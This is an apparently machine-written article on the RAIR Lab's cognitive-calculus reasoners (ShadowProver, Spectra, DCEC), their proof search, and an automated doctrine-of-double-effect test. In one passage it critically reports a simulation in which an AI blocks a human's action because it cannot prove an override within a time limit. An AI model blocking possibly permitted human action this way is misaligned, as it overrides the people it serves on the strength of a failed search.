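# ShadowProver, Spectra and the RAIR Lab's other reasoners for cognitive calculi

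## The logic these programs reason in

The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, builds artificial intelligence out of formal logic. Its programs store information as logical formulae and choose actions by proving further formulae from them. Selmer Bringsjord, a professor of computer science and cognitive science, directs the lab. ShadowProver searches for proofs, Spectra searches for plans (sequences of actions that reach a goal), and ShadowAdjudicator weighs arguments that lead to conflicting conclusions. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu designed and wrote ShadowProver and Spectra, and Michael Giancola led the work on ShadowAdjudicator, according to the author notes of a 2024 paper from the lab, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*. Both men have since left, and the lab's *Current Members* page lists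 Govindarajulu (doctorate 2013) at Meta and Giancola (doctorate 2023) at Charles River Analytics.

These programs reason in logics that the lab calls cognitive calculi. A cognitive calculus has operators for mental states and obligations, and its rules of inference determine what those operators mean. Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord built the first one to model the false-belief task, according to *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018). In this psychological test, a child has to predict that someone will look for an object where she left it, even though another person has since moved it. The lab's main calculus today, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), descends from that first one ("deontic" means "about obligation").

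### First-order logic and the event calculus

First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects. It has names (Moe), function expressions that identify one object by its relation to another (owner(knife)), and predicates (Killer(Moe), "Moe is the killer"). It joins statements with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and it has the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Γ ⊢ φ means that the formula φ can be proved from the set of formulae Γ. First-order logic is extensional, meaning that whether a formula is true depends only on which objects its terms refer to. If two terms refer to the same object, a proof may swap one for the other anywhere.

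The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a set of axioms for reasoning about change. Later versions state them in first-order logic. It describes the world by fluents, conditions that can hold at one time and not at another. Events start and stop fluents, and one axiom does most of the work:

happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → Holds(f, t₂)

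Here clipped(t₁, f, t₂) means that some event between the two times ended f. Suppose someone moves a red block onto a table at time 1. The fluent on(red, table) begins to hold, and it still holds at time 4 unless something has moved the block in between. A reasoner has to assume that no unrecorded event took place to conclude that the block is still on the table. Proof with the event calculus is therefore non-monotonic. A new premise, such as that someone picked the block up at time 3, can overturn an old conclusion, which never happens in plain first-order logic.

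### The operators and rules of DCEC

DCEC extends the event calculus with agents that have minds and duties. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives its grammar and rules in an appendix. Every term has a sort, much as every variable in a typed programming language has a type. The important sorts are Agent (human or not), Moment (a point in time), Event, ActionType (an action in the abstract, such as eating) and Fluent. The function action(a, α) makes an event from an agent and an action type, so happens(action(jack, eating), t) means that Jack eats at time t.

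On top of this come the modal operators, symbols that apply to a whole statement:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
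| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | a desires at t that the fluent f hold at t′ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, ψ) | at t, if φ is the case, a ought to make it the case that ψ |

The obligation operator takes two statements, a circumstance and a duty, because older logics with a plain "it ought to be that ψ" produce contradictions. Roderick Chisholm gave the classic case in 1963. Jones ought to visit his neighbors; it ought to be that if he visits, he tells them he is coming; if he does not visit, he ought not to tell them; and he does not visit. Standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. When the operator includes the circumstance, the two duties about telling apply in different circumstances and need not conflict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their operator blocks the standard list of such paradoxes, but they do not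 include a proof. Their grammar also requires the duty, ψ, to be a statement that some agent performs or does not perform an action. Their own trolley example breaks this rule because its duty is that two people never die, which is an outcome, not an action.

Since φ can itself contain operators, formulae nest. One example comes from workshop slides by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*:

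B(robert, t₃, B(host, t₂, B(robert, t₁, Holds(wealthy(host), t₀))))

The lab's software derived a formula that reads in English as "Robert believes at time t₃ that his host believed at t₂ that Robert believed at t₁ that the host was wealthy at t₀." It used two premises, both common knowledge: anyone who displays wealth is wealthy, and Robert perceives his host displaying wealth.

Inference schemata, rule patterns that say which formula may follow from which others, license each step of such a derivation. Five of those in the 2017 appendix give the flavor of the system:

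- R₁: C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)). It is common knowledge that whoever perceives φ knows φ.
- R₂: C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)). It is common knowledge that whoever knows φ believes φ.
- R₃: from C(t, φ), infer K(a₁, t₁, … K(aₙ, tₙ, φ) …) for any agents and any times from t onward.
- R_B: from B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer B(a, t₂, φ). An agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. R_K is the same rule for knowledge.
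- R₁₄: if a believes φ, believes that it ought to bring about χ when φ, and really does have that obligation, then a intends χ.

Robert knows from R₃ that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy, and from R₁ that his host is displaying wealth, because he perceives it. R₂ then gives him a belief in both, and R_B gives him a belief in the conclusion that his host is wealthy. Because the premises, R₁ and R₂ are common knowledge, the host can reproduce Robert's reasoning, and Robert can reproduce the host's, which yields the outer two layers.

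These rules describe very idealized agents. Another schema, R₄, infers φ from K(a, t, φ), and together with R₁ it implies that nobody ever misperceives. The lab later relaxed this in the inductive calculus of the 2024 paper, where a perception supports a belief only at strength 4 out of a maximum of 5, because the perception might be an illusion. R_B makes every agent believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that normal humans do not reason like this, and say the rule better suits organizations and other deliberate, strategic actors.

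R_B also carries each belief forward to every later moment, because any formula follows from itself. This is harmless when the beliefs are about different times, since "the milk was in the fridge at noon" and "the milk was gone by one" are compatible. But an agent that changes its mind about where the milk was at noon holds both the old belief and the new one, and by the same rule it then believes everything. As printed, the schema doesn't let an agent withdraw a belief. R₁₄ is similarly strict because it rules out an agent that accepts a real duty but doesn't intend to carry it out.

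### The owner of the knife

Why add operators at all, when first-order logic could have an ordinary predicate called "knows"? The 2017 appendix answers with a five-line proof. A detective a has worked out that whoever owns the knife is the killer, but has no idea who owns it. In fact Moe does. Treat K as an ordinary predicate, leave out the times, and write the facts down:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). Premise: a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
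2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). Premise: a does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Premise: Moe owns the knife.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)). From 1 and 3, by putting "Moe" in place of "owner(knife)".
5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The premises can all be true together, and detective stories depend on situations like this one. The error is in line 4. First-order logic lets a proof swap two names for the same thing anywhere, but whether a person knows something can depend on which name is used. Logicians call such a context intensional (with an s; an intention is only one example). DCEC does not allow the step from 1 and 3 to 4, and ShadowProver enforces this by hiding modal formulae from its first-order engine. If the detective finds out who owns the knife, K(a, Moe = owner(knife)) is added to the premises. Line 4 then follows legitimately by the closure rule R_K, and premise 2 is no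 longer true.

The same problem arises if one stays inside the event calculus and represents belief with a fluent belief(a, f), as the RAIR Lab points out on its page about the calculus. There are more sophisticated first-order encodings, such as treating the known statement as a quoted string. In 2012, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu worked through a series of stronger encodings and derived inconsistencies from those too. The lab writes that such schemes "all seem to fail", which summarizes the failed attempts but doesn't prove that no encoding can succeed.

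### Meaning without possible worlds

The knife example makes a case for intensional operators but leaves open how to define them. Most modal logicians use possible worlds, so that a knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with what a knows. That definition also blocks line 4, because the knife has different owners in different worlds that the detective cannot rule out. The lab instead relies on inference schemata alone to give formulas their meaning. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* page describes the construction, which starts from a logical system consisting of a language, a set of inference schemata and a formal semantics. The next step adds operators for mental verbs such as knowing and desiring, along with a way to say that one formula is provable from others. The semantics is then removed, and schemata are added for the new operators.

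The idea is known as proof-theoretic semantics and goes back to Gerhard Gentzen's work on natural deduction in the 1930s. It looks natural enough for "and", since someone who can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and can infer each of them from "A and B", seems to fully understand the word.

In the 2019 slides, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept possible worlds as an account of necessity and possibility but reject them for belief and knowledge. They write that possible worlds are not cognitively realistic. The usual reason for that complaint is that an agent in such a model believes every consequence of its beliefs, but R_B has the same effect. They also object that knowledge requires an argument or justification, which is hard to model with worlds. The lab's approach does better on this point, since every formula its prover derives comes with a proof that a person can inspect, although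 K(a, t, φ) has no place to record the agent's own reasons.

The slides also argue that proof comes first even in ordinary logic. The textbook definition makes φ → ψ true when, if φ is true, then ψ is true. The "if … then" in that definition belongs to the logician's own reasoning, and no truth table defines it. This is a fair objection to the view that truth tables can explain reasoning without presupposing any. But a person who applies an inference rule also has to grasp that if the premises fit the pattern, then the conclusion may follow, so explaining reasoning by rules leads to the same regress.

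Bringsjord's own rejection is older. The 2024 paper traces it to his 1985 argument against defining a possible world as a maximal consistent set of propositions, which is a consistent set that contains, for every proposition, either that proposition or its negation. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members. But for each subset of a world there is a separate proposition about that subset, and the world must contain either that proposition or its negation. The world would then have at least as many members as subsets, which is impossible.

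Christopher Menzel replied in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds* (1986) that the definition can be kept, but only by abandoning the power set axiom, which guarantees that the subsets of a set themselves form a set. Patrick Grim, who had used similar reasoning to argue that there is no set of all truths, objected in *On Sets and Worlds* (1986) that this gave up too much, and he doubted that it would avoid the paradox. He rebuilt the paradox without the axiom by arguing that, within the supposed set of all truths, the subset of truths about sets of truths would be larger than the whole set. Bringsjord himself later accepted giving up the axiom in order to keep a set of all truths.

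The dispute hardly affects modal logic, whoever is right. In the models that Saul Kripke made standard, a world can be any object, such as a number, and need not be built out of propositions. The 1985 argument counts against one philosophical account of what worlds are, so the lab's case against possible-worlds semantics has to rest on the reasons in the slides.

Logicians normally show that a rule is sound by proving that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, with truth defined by models. DCEC keeps the standard semantics for its first-order part, but without models for belief, knowledge and obligation, it has no independent standard of truth against which to test the rules for them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that any new construct is acceptable as long as it has "appropriate inference schemata". Arthur Prior had shown in 1960 why "appropriate" needs a definition.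 He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" infer B. With both rules, any statement can be derived from any other. Nuel Belnap answered in 1962 that new rules are admissible only if they make nothing new provable in the old vocabulary.

DCEC's printed schemata pass Belnap's test as far as first-order logic goes. Deleting every modal operator and reading O(a, t, φ, ψ) as φ → ψ turns each schema into an ordinary valid inference; R₁, for example, becomes φ → φ. The schemata therefore cannot produce a contradiction from consistent premises that contain no operators. The test is weak, though, because the absurd principle φ → B(a, t, φ), that everyone believes every truth, also passes, so whether a rule is right about belief remains a matter of judgment.

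The lab has something closer to a standard for one small fragment. The 2019 slides define a system with "not", "or" and a belief operator, but no times, quantifiers or obligations. Each agent gets a structure made up of a set of propositional formulae and a further structure for every agent it has beliefs about. A propositional formula is true in a structure if the structure's formulae prove it, and B(a, φ) is true if φ is true in the structure for a. (The clause for negation, that ¬φ is true when φ is not, must be meant only for formulae about belief; otherwise an empty structure would make ¬p both true and not true.) The slides then argue that resolution, a basic rule of automated proof, preserves truth in these structures. Such a structure is effectively a model that uses proofs instead of possible worlds. Nothing comparable exists for the full calculus, and the 2024 paper treats soundness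 and completeness as out of scope on the grounds that the approach is purely proof-theoretic.

### What a logic of ethics needs

The lab accepted these difficulties because it wanted to state ethical principles that simpler logics cannot express. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists what a logic must have to express such principles. Its test case is a version of the doctrine of double effect (a principle about when a harmful act is permissible) extended to cover self-sacrifice.

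The logic needs several modalities, because the principle refers to what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. Those modalities need time indices, because only the intentions an agent has when it acts are relevant. The logic also needs quantifiers to compare actions and rank them by their consequences. Less obviously, it needs belief about oneself, which philosophers call *de se* belief, because the extended doctrine lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that the harm will fall on itself alone. In a version of the knife problem, a soldier who knows that the person nearest the grenade will die, but doesn't realize that she is that person, does not meet this condition.

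The program that works with the logic needs built-in theories of simple arithmetic and causation so that it can compute what an action would bring about. It must present its reasoning in a form that people can understand and verify. Given a situation, it must be able to identify the most ethical action available as well as check whether a proposed one is acceptable. Govindarajulu and colleagues left uncertainty and counterfactuals off the core list of requirements, though they allow that some ethical theories may need both. The small calculus they used to present their proof algorithm, with operators only for belief, obligation and goals, meets every requirement on the logic except *de se* belief.

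## How ShadowProver searches for a proof

ShadowProver leaves the ordinary logical steps of a proof to an existing first-order theorem prover and handles the modal operators itself. Decades of engineering have made first-order provers fast, and the lab wanted that speed without giving up intensional operators. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two more direct ways to do this and reject both.

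One is to write "believes" and "knows" as ordinary predicates. This is the fastest method, but it leads to contradictions like the one about the owner of the knife. The other is to write the whole proof theory in first-order logic. Formulae then become data, and axioms describe which of them follow from which others, for example:

Provable(x) ∧ Provable(implies(x, y)) → Provable(y)

A first-order prover working from such axioms acts as an interpreter for a program, and it has to search even for steps it could normally take at once. The method is accurate, but it is "excruciatingly slow" according to the notes that accompany RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* code. Govindarajulu and colleagues give no timings.

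### Shadowing and the loop

Before each call to the first-order prover, ShadowProver replaces every modal formula with a plain letter, called its shadow. Each distinct formula gets its own letter, which is used wherever that formula appears. In the knife example, K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) becomes p and K(a, Killer(Moe)) becomes q, so the prover cannot use the equation Moe = owner(knife) to turn p into q or to derive a contradiction from p and ¬q.

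The program then works in rounds:

1. Shadow all the premises and the goal.
2. Ask SNARK, a first-order prover from the research institute SRI, to prove the shadowed goal from the shadowed premises. If it succeeds, return the proof.
3. If it fails, go back to the unshadowed premises and add whatever the modal schemata license. Also reason forward inside each modal context: take what an agent believes as a set of premises, run the same procedure on that set, and record the results as further beliefs of the agent.
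4. If this has added nothing new, return "fail". Otherwise start again with the larger set of premises.

Step 3 is recursive, so the program can handle beliefs about beliefs. Within Robert's beliefs, a statement about what his host believes is another modal formula, with its own shadow and inner context. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose SNARK because it is easy to extend with outside code and comes with theories of simple arithmetic and lists. ShadowProver isn't tied to DCEC, because users can add their own inference schemata in a special-purpose language.

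The 2019 paper presents the algorithm for its small calculus, C¹. The formulae use predicates, "not", "or", "for every", the operators B and O, and G(a, t, ψ), which means that a has ψ as a goal at t. C¹ has three schemata:

| Schema | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| I_R | φ ∨ χ and ψ ∨ ¬χ′ | (φ ∨ ψ)θ |
| I_B | B(a, t₁, φ ∨ χ) and B(a, t₂, ψ ∨ ¬χ′) | B(a, t, (φ ∨ ψ)θ), for any t no earlier than t₁ and t₂ |
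| I_O | B(a, φ) and B(a, O(a, φ, ψ)) | G(a, ψ) |

I_R is resolution, the rule that many first-order provers rely on. If one statement contains χ as an alternative and another contains its denial, the two alternatives cancel and the rest remains. The symbol θ stands for whatever substitution of terms for variables makes χ and χ′ identical. I_B is the same rule inside one agent's beliefs. I_O turns a believed duty into a goal, which makes it looser than DCEC's R₁₄, since that schema also requires the duty to be real. (The printed I_O leaves out the times that the grammar of C¹ calls for.)

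Suppose that a watches over a building with a leaky roof:

- B(a, 1, Rain → Wet): a believes at time 1 that if it rains, the floor gets wet.
- B(a, 2, Rain): a believes at time 2 that it is raining.
- B(a, 3, Wet) → Alarm: if a believes at time 3 that the floor is wet, the alarm sounds.

The goal is Alarm. In the first round SNARK receives p₁, p₂ and p₃ → Alarm, and it fails because it cannot derive p₃. The program then applies I_B to the first two premises. Rain → Wet is equivalent to ¬Rain ∨ Wet, which resolves with Rain to give Wet, and time 3 is later than both beliefs, so the program adds B(a, 3, Wet). In the second round SNARK receives this belief as p₃ and derives Alarm from p₃ and p₃ → Alarm in one step.

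C¹ is weaker than the program it illustrates. The paper says that beliefs propagate forward in time, but I_B moves a belief forward only by resolving it with another. In this example, a comes to believe at time 3 that the floor is wet, but no schema yields B(a, 3, Rain). C¹ also can't prove the result in the paper's Python example, where the program starts from John's belief that he is happy and his belief that he is smiling, and proves that he believes their conjunction. Resolution can't build that conjunction because neither belief contains the denial of the other. DCEC's closure rule R_B covers both cases.

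### Where the published sketch breaks down

The printed definition of shadowing fails on the alarm example. It assigns level 0 to purely propositional formulae, level 1 to formulae with predicates or quantifiers, and level 2 to formulae that contain anything modal. Shadowing a formula to level 1 replaces every sub-formula of a higher level. But B(a, 3, Wet) → Alarm contains a modal formula, so the whole premise has level 2 and becomes a single letter. SNARK then can't use the conditional, and the second round fails like the first. The RAIR Lab's web page on *ShadowProver* gives the rule that works, which replaces only atomic modal formulae, those that start with a modal operator, and keeps the connectives around them. The 2017 paper also mentions modal atoms, so the printed definition looks like a slip in writing up the algorithm.

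The definition of a proof also has a slip. It requires every line except the last to follow from earlier lines by a schema, and it omits the premises. Read literally, it would count any single formula as a proof of itself from no premises.

Variables cause more serious trouble. For example, two statements about a detective *a* might be that there is someone *a* believes is guilty, and that there is someone *a* does not believe is guilty.

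∃x B(a, t, Guilty(x)) and ∃x ¬B(a, t, Guilty(x))

Both can easily be true. But B(a, t, Guilty(x)) is an atomic modal formula, so either version of the definition replaces it with a letter s, and the variable x disappears. The two statements become ∃x s and ∃x ¬s, which amount to s and ¬s, and SNARK can prove anything from that contradiction. The substitution also blocks valid inferences. B(a, t, P(Moe)) should follow from ∀x B(a, t, P(x)), but the two modal formulae get different letters, so SNARK can't derive it.

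The shadow could keep its variable, as s(x), which would make the two statements about the detective consistent again. But if the prover treats s(Moe) as the shadow of B(a, t, Guilty(Moe)), it may replace Moe with owner(knife) inside it, which brings back the knife contradiction. A sound version has to distinguish believing of a certain man that he is guilty from believing a statement that refers to him by a particular name or description. W. V. Quine discussed this distinction in 1956. Neither published description of shadowing makes it, although the program may contain a safeguard that they omit.

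The shadowing step is sound when no variable crosses into a modal formula, because each letter then stands for one fixed formula, and putting the formulae back into a first-order proof leaves it valid. Completeness is harder even then. Suppose that either Alice believes it is raining or she believes the sprinkler is on, and that she also believes either one makes the grass wet. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes DCEC as based on natural deduction with all the usual rules for "or", so in DCEC one can take the two cases in turn and conclude that she believes the grass is wet. The loop has no step for this, because it applies I_B only to beliefs it already has outright, and here it has the beliefs about the rain and the sprinkler only as alternatives.

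The loop may also run forever. If a believes that Eve is a person and that every person's mother is a person, each round adds a new belief, first that Eve's mother is a person, then that her grandmother is, and so on. The loop never reaches a round that produces nothing new. I_B causes a similar problem because its conclusion can be drawn at every later moment, and C¹ has infinitely many moments. A program can avoid this by using only the times that occur in the problem. In full DCEC, R₃ can nest knowledge of anything commonly known to any depth, so the program must limit the depth too. If there are no variables and the list of times is finite, C¹ can produce only finitely many different formulae, and the loop must stop.

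SNARK itself may fail to return, too. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every first-order formula whether it is provable, so a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. The pseudocode assumes that the prover always returns a proof or "fail". In practice the search needs a time limit, so "fail" may mean only that time ran out. In one simulation in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, the AI blocks a human action after it proves the action impermissible and can't prove that the doctrine of double effect provides an override. If an override existed but its proof took longer than the time limit, the AI would still block the action.

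### Benchmarks and the possible-worlds route

In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues left proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. They also wrote that they couldn't compare ShadowProver directly with other modal provers because no similar system existed for DCEC, and they planned to isolate fragments that would allow a comparison. The lab does not appear to have published the proofs or the comparison since. The available timings come from Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), where the inferences in a dinner-party example about Robert and his wealthy host took about 0.9 seconds and some purely first-order ones took about 0.1 milliseconds. The gap suggests that modal reasoning takes most of the time, but one example isn't enough to show how search time grows with harder problems.

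Researchers outside the lab have tested another way of reusing classical provers, which translates the possible-worlds definition of a modal operator into classical logic. A belief operator for an agent comes with a relation r, where r(w, v) means that in world w the agent cannot rule out world v. "The agent believes φ" is then true in w exactly when

∀v (¬r(w, v) ∨ φ(v))

Higher-order logic can quantify over functions and predicates as well as objects. In it, each modal formula becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and the modal operator becomes a function that acts on those functions. Extra axioms about the accessibility relation r select the modal system. *Theorem Provers For Every Normal Modal Logic* (Gleissner, Steen and Benzmüller, 2017) presents a preprocessor that does this translation automatically, so any compatible higher-order prover can be used for modal logic.

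Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2022), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, compared this approach with provers built specially for modal logic. They took 580 problems with a single modal operator from a standard library and posed each in five modal systems, with three assumptions about whether the same objects exist in every world. Another 20 problems had several operators, for 8,720 in all. Each prover had 60 seconds per problem. The special-purpose provers, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M, support four of the five systems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 1,740 in each of those four, with the strongest individual prover of each type:

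| System | Theorems proved: MleanCoP | Theorems proved: Vampire, on first-order translations | Non-theorems refuted: nanoCoP-M | Non-theorems refuted: Nitpick, on higher-order translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 558 | 540 | 738 | 961 |
| M | 727 | 710 | 397 | 626 |
| S4 | 908 | 843 | 299 | 491 |
| S5 | 1,145 | 1,252 | 172 | 307 |

The two approaches prove almost the same number of theorems, 3,338 for MleanCoP and 3,345 for Vampire. Translation is clearly better at refuting conjectures. Nitpick refutes a conjecture by building a counterexample, a set of worlds in which the premises hold and the conjecture does not. ShadowProver can't do this because a cognitive calculus has no models in which to look for a counterexample, so its "fail" is much weaker evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow.

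In the comparison, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M also gave opposite answers on 11 problems. After checking the answers by hand and against the translations, Steen and colleagues concluded that nanoCoP-M was probably unsound. ShadowProver was not tested, but a shared benchmark could show whether it makes the mistake with variables that its published definition allows.

Such a test looks feasible for the belief part of C¹. The translation would give each agent a separate relation for each time and require that any world the agent considers possible at a later time was also possible for it earlier. Beliefs would then persist, as in the lab's calculus. In the alarm example, every world that agent a considers possible at time 3 was already possible for it at times 1 and 2, so Rain → Wet and Rain hold in that world, and so does Wet. The translation would also block the bad substitution in the knife example,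 provided its users specify that a term may refer to different objects in different worlds.

The published results don't show that translation would do well on DCEC as a whole. The library's problems use plain "necessarily" and "possibly" operators, while DCEC has time indices, a two-place obligation operator and schemata that link belief to duty and intention. The 20 problems with several operators are closest to what the lab needs, and the higher-order systems together solved all of them, though the sample is small. Translation also has the practical drawback that its proofs are written in terms of worlds and accessibility relations, and Steen and colleagues list converting them back into the original modal logic as further work. ShadowProver's proofs stay closer to statements about what agents believe and ought to do, which suits the lab because it wants reasoning that people can check.

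### The code and its uses

Govindarajulu's original repository is public, and the 2019 paper calls the prover an open-source Java library. The paper also cites a 2017 record on Zenodo, an archive for research data and software, titled *ShadowProver: A Fast and Exact Prover for Higher-order Modal Logic*. The RAIR Lab's list, *Computational Reasoners*, describes the program as written in Lisp. Both descriptions have some basis, since one of the lab's copies is about half Common Lisp and about a quarter Java. That copy, which exists to serve ShadowAdjudicator, has been read-only since the lab archived it on October 11, 2023. Its GitHub page shows no license, so despite the "open-source" label, anyone who wants to reuse the code should ask permission.

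The lab now points users to a separate repository. According to the installation notes for *ShadowProver*, the prover needs Java 8 and the build tool Maven, and has been known to fail on newer versions of Java. The notes for *Spectra*, however, require Java 17 and include building ShadowProver in the same setup. ShadowProver may build on Java 17 but fail to run, so it's worth trying its tutorial problems before relying on the two together. The Python interface, which runs the prover in a Docker container, is on Govindarajulu's own branch. Spectra's repository, which depends on version 1.40 of the prover, was last changed on February 3, 2025, according to the *spectra* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

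*Eminence Prover*, a newer program, also uses shadowing, but it can call several different provers, whereas ShadowProver relies on SNARK. It targets DCEC and its inductive variant.

The lab's earlier prover for DCEC, Talos, is a Python program built around the first-order prover SPASS. RAIR Lab's *TALOS* page describes it as fast on most proofs but its proof output as "bare bones at best", which is a drawback in a system meant to justify its ethical decisions. Talos also ran as a web service for users with an access key. A robotics group at Tufts University wrote an interface to it, documented in Tufts HRI Lab's *Class DCEC*. The interface let a robot's belief system add facts, retract them and ask for proofs, but it could not return bindings, the values that answer a question such as "who is in the room?"

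People can also use ShadowProver without writing code. Govindarajulu and colleagues built it into HyperSlate, a graphical proof assistant where users lay out proofs as networks of boxes and arrows. A user can draw arrows from assumptions to a conclusion and have the prover fill in the reasoning between them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu produced the dinner-party proofs this way. HyperSlate is now a commercial product and part of a platform called HyperLogic. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) report that about 2,200 people have used the platform, for about 70,000 proofs or arguments, in *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs*, a set of slides for a US intelligence research agency. They list DCEC among the platform's research and experimental logics and mention more than ten automated reasoners, but do not name ShadowProver as one of them.

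## How the programs judge whether an action is permissible

The lab's main test case is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine in 2017, partly because it matches how people judge. They cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which a large number of people responded to moral dilemmas in line with the doctrine, whatever their ethical outlook. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge a robot's choice in such a dilemma differently from a human's. People may therefore want robots to follow a different principle from the one that fits their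 judgments about humans.

### The conditions

The program tests one action α, which agent a would perform at time t in situation σ. It works from a set of background formulae Γ and looks ahead as far as a horizon H. A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each time, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. α_I is the set of fluents that the action starts, and α_T is the set that it ends. The action complies with the doctrine if it meets F1 to F4:

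| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | Its net utility exceeds a threshold γ. | Γ ⊢ Σ (Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_I − Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_T) > γ, where the outer sum runs over y from t + 1 to H |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect. | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for a good f in α_I, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for a bad f in α_T |
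| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad f in α_I, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for every good f in α_T |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one. | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for bad f and good g, with three variants for fluents that do not hold |

A fifth condition, F5, would require the agent to prefer a different situation in which it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the program because it calls for counterfactual reasoning, which is computationally hard.

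F1 seems to contain an extra negation. O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(…)) means that a ought not to perform α, so it is already a prohibition. The condition as printed holds when Γ does not prove the denial of that prohibition. An action that Γ proves forbidden would therefore pass, provided Γ is consistent, and an action that Γ proves allowed would fail. The published conference version has the same negation in a list of what a system must reveal about itself, where Govindarajulu and Bringsjord label ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) a prohibition although it amounts to a permission.

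Deleting the stray ¬ gives Γ ⊬ O(…), which permits any action that the program can't prove forbidden. A stricter repair, Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), requires a proof that the action is allowed. If ShadowProver runs out of time before it proves the action forbidden, the lenient version permits it. F3b carries the same risk because it also depends on not finding a proof.

### What counts as a means

The event calculus has no way to express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added an operator, ▷. They test for this relation by removing the things involved in the first effect and checking whether the second still happens. If someone breaks a window by throwing a stone, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so the throw was a means to breaking the window.

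Two auxiliary definitions make this precise. ⊙(f) is the set of names and function expressions in the fluent f, so ⊙(hungry(jack)) is {jack}. ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulae in Γ that mention nothing in θ, which describes the world without those things. ▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) is then provable from Γ when t₂ is later than t₁ and the following conditional is true:

if Γ ⊢ Holds(f, t₁) and Γ ⊢ Holds(g, t₂), then Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

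The formula is wrong to subtract ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) from Γ. ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) already describes the world without the stone, so the subtraction leaves only the formulae that mention the stone. The accompanying prose describes removing the formulae that contain the entities in f, so the formula should read ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂). The conference version appears to have the same subtraction.

Even when corrected, the test is crude because it removes every formula about an object, not just those about the harm. Suppose a vaccine gives a patient a day of fever as a side effect and, a week later, immunity. Removing every formula about the patient removes the immunity as well as the fever. Since the event calculus assumes that a condition doesn't hold if nothing has started it, the test would classify the fever as a means to immunity, and F4 would forbid the vaccination. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge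 that the definition becomes less intuitive when two effects share an object, and call it "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

### Switching and pushing

They tried the conditions on two trolley problems from Hauser's study. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who can't get off the track in time. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill P3. The trolley advances one position per time step. P1 and P2 are at positions 4 and 5, and P3, if pushed, lands at position 3.

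Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. If F2 is read literally, both actions fail it. Each one starts the fluent "P3 is dead", which contributes −1 at every step. Nobody is dead yet when the agent acts, so the action ends no deaths, and the two people saved add nothing to the sum. An action can pass F2 only if preventing a death counts as ending one. Each step then contributes −1 − (−2) = +1, which is above the threshold. With only one person on the main track, the total would be 0, which explains the paper's footnote that the exact number doesn't matter as long as it is greater than one. The program may count prevented deaths by comparing outcomes, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each scenario both with and without the action.

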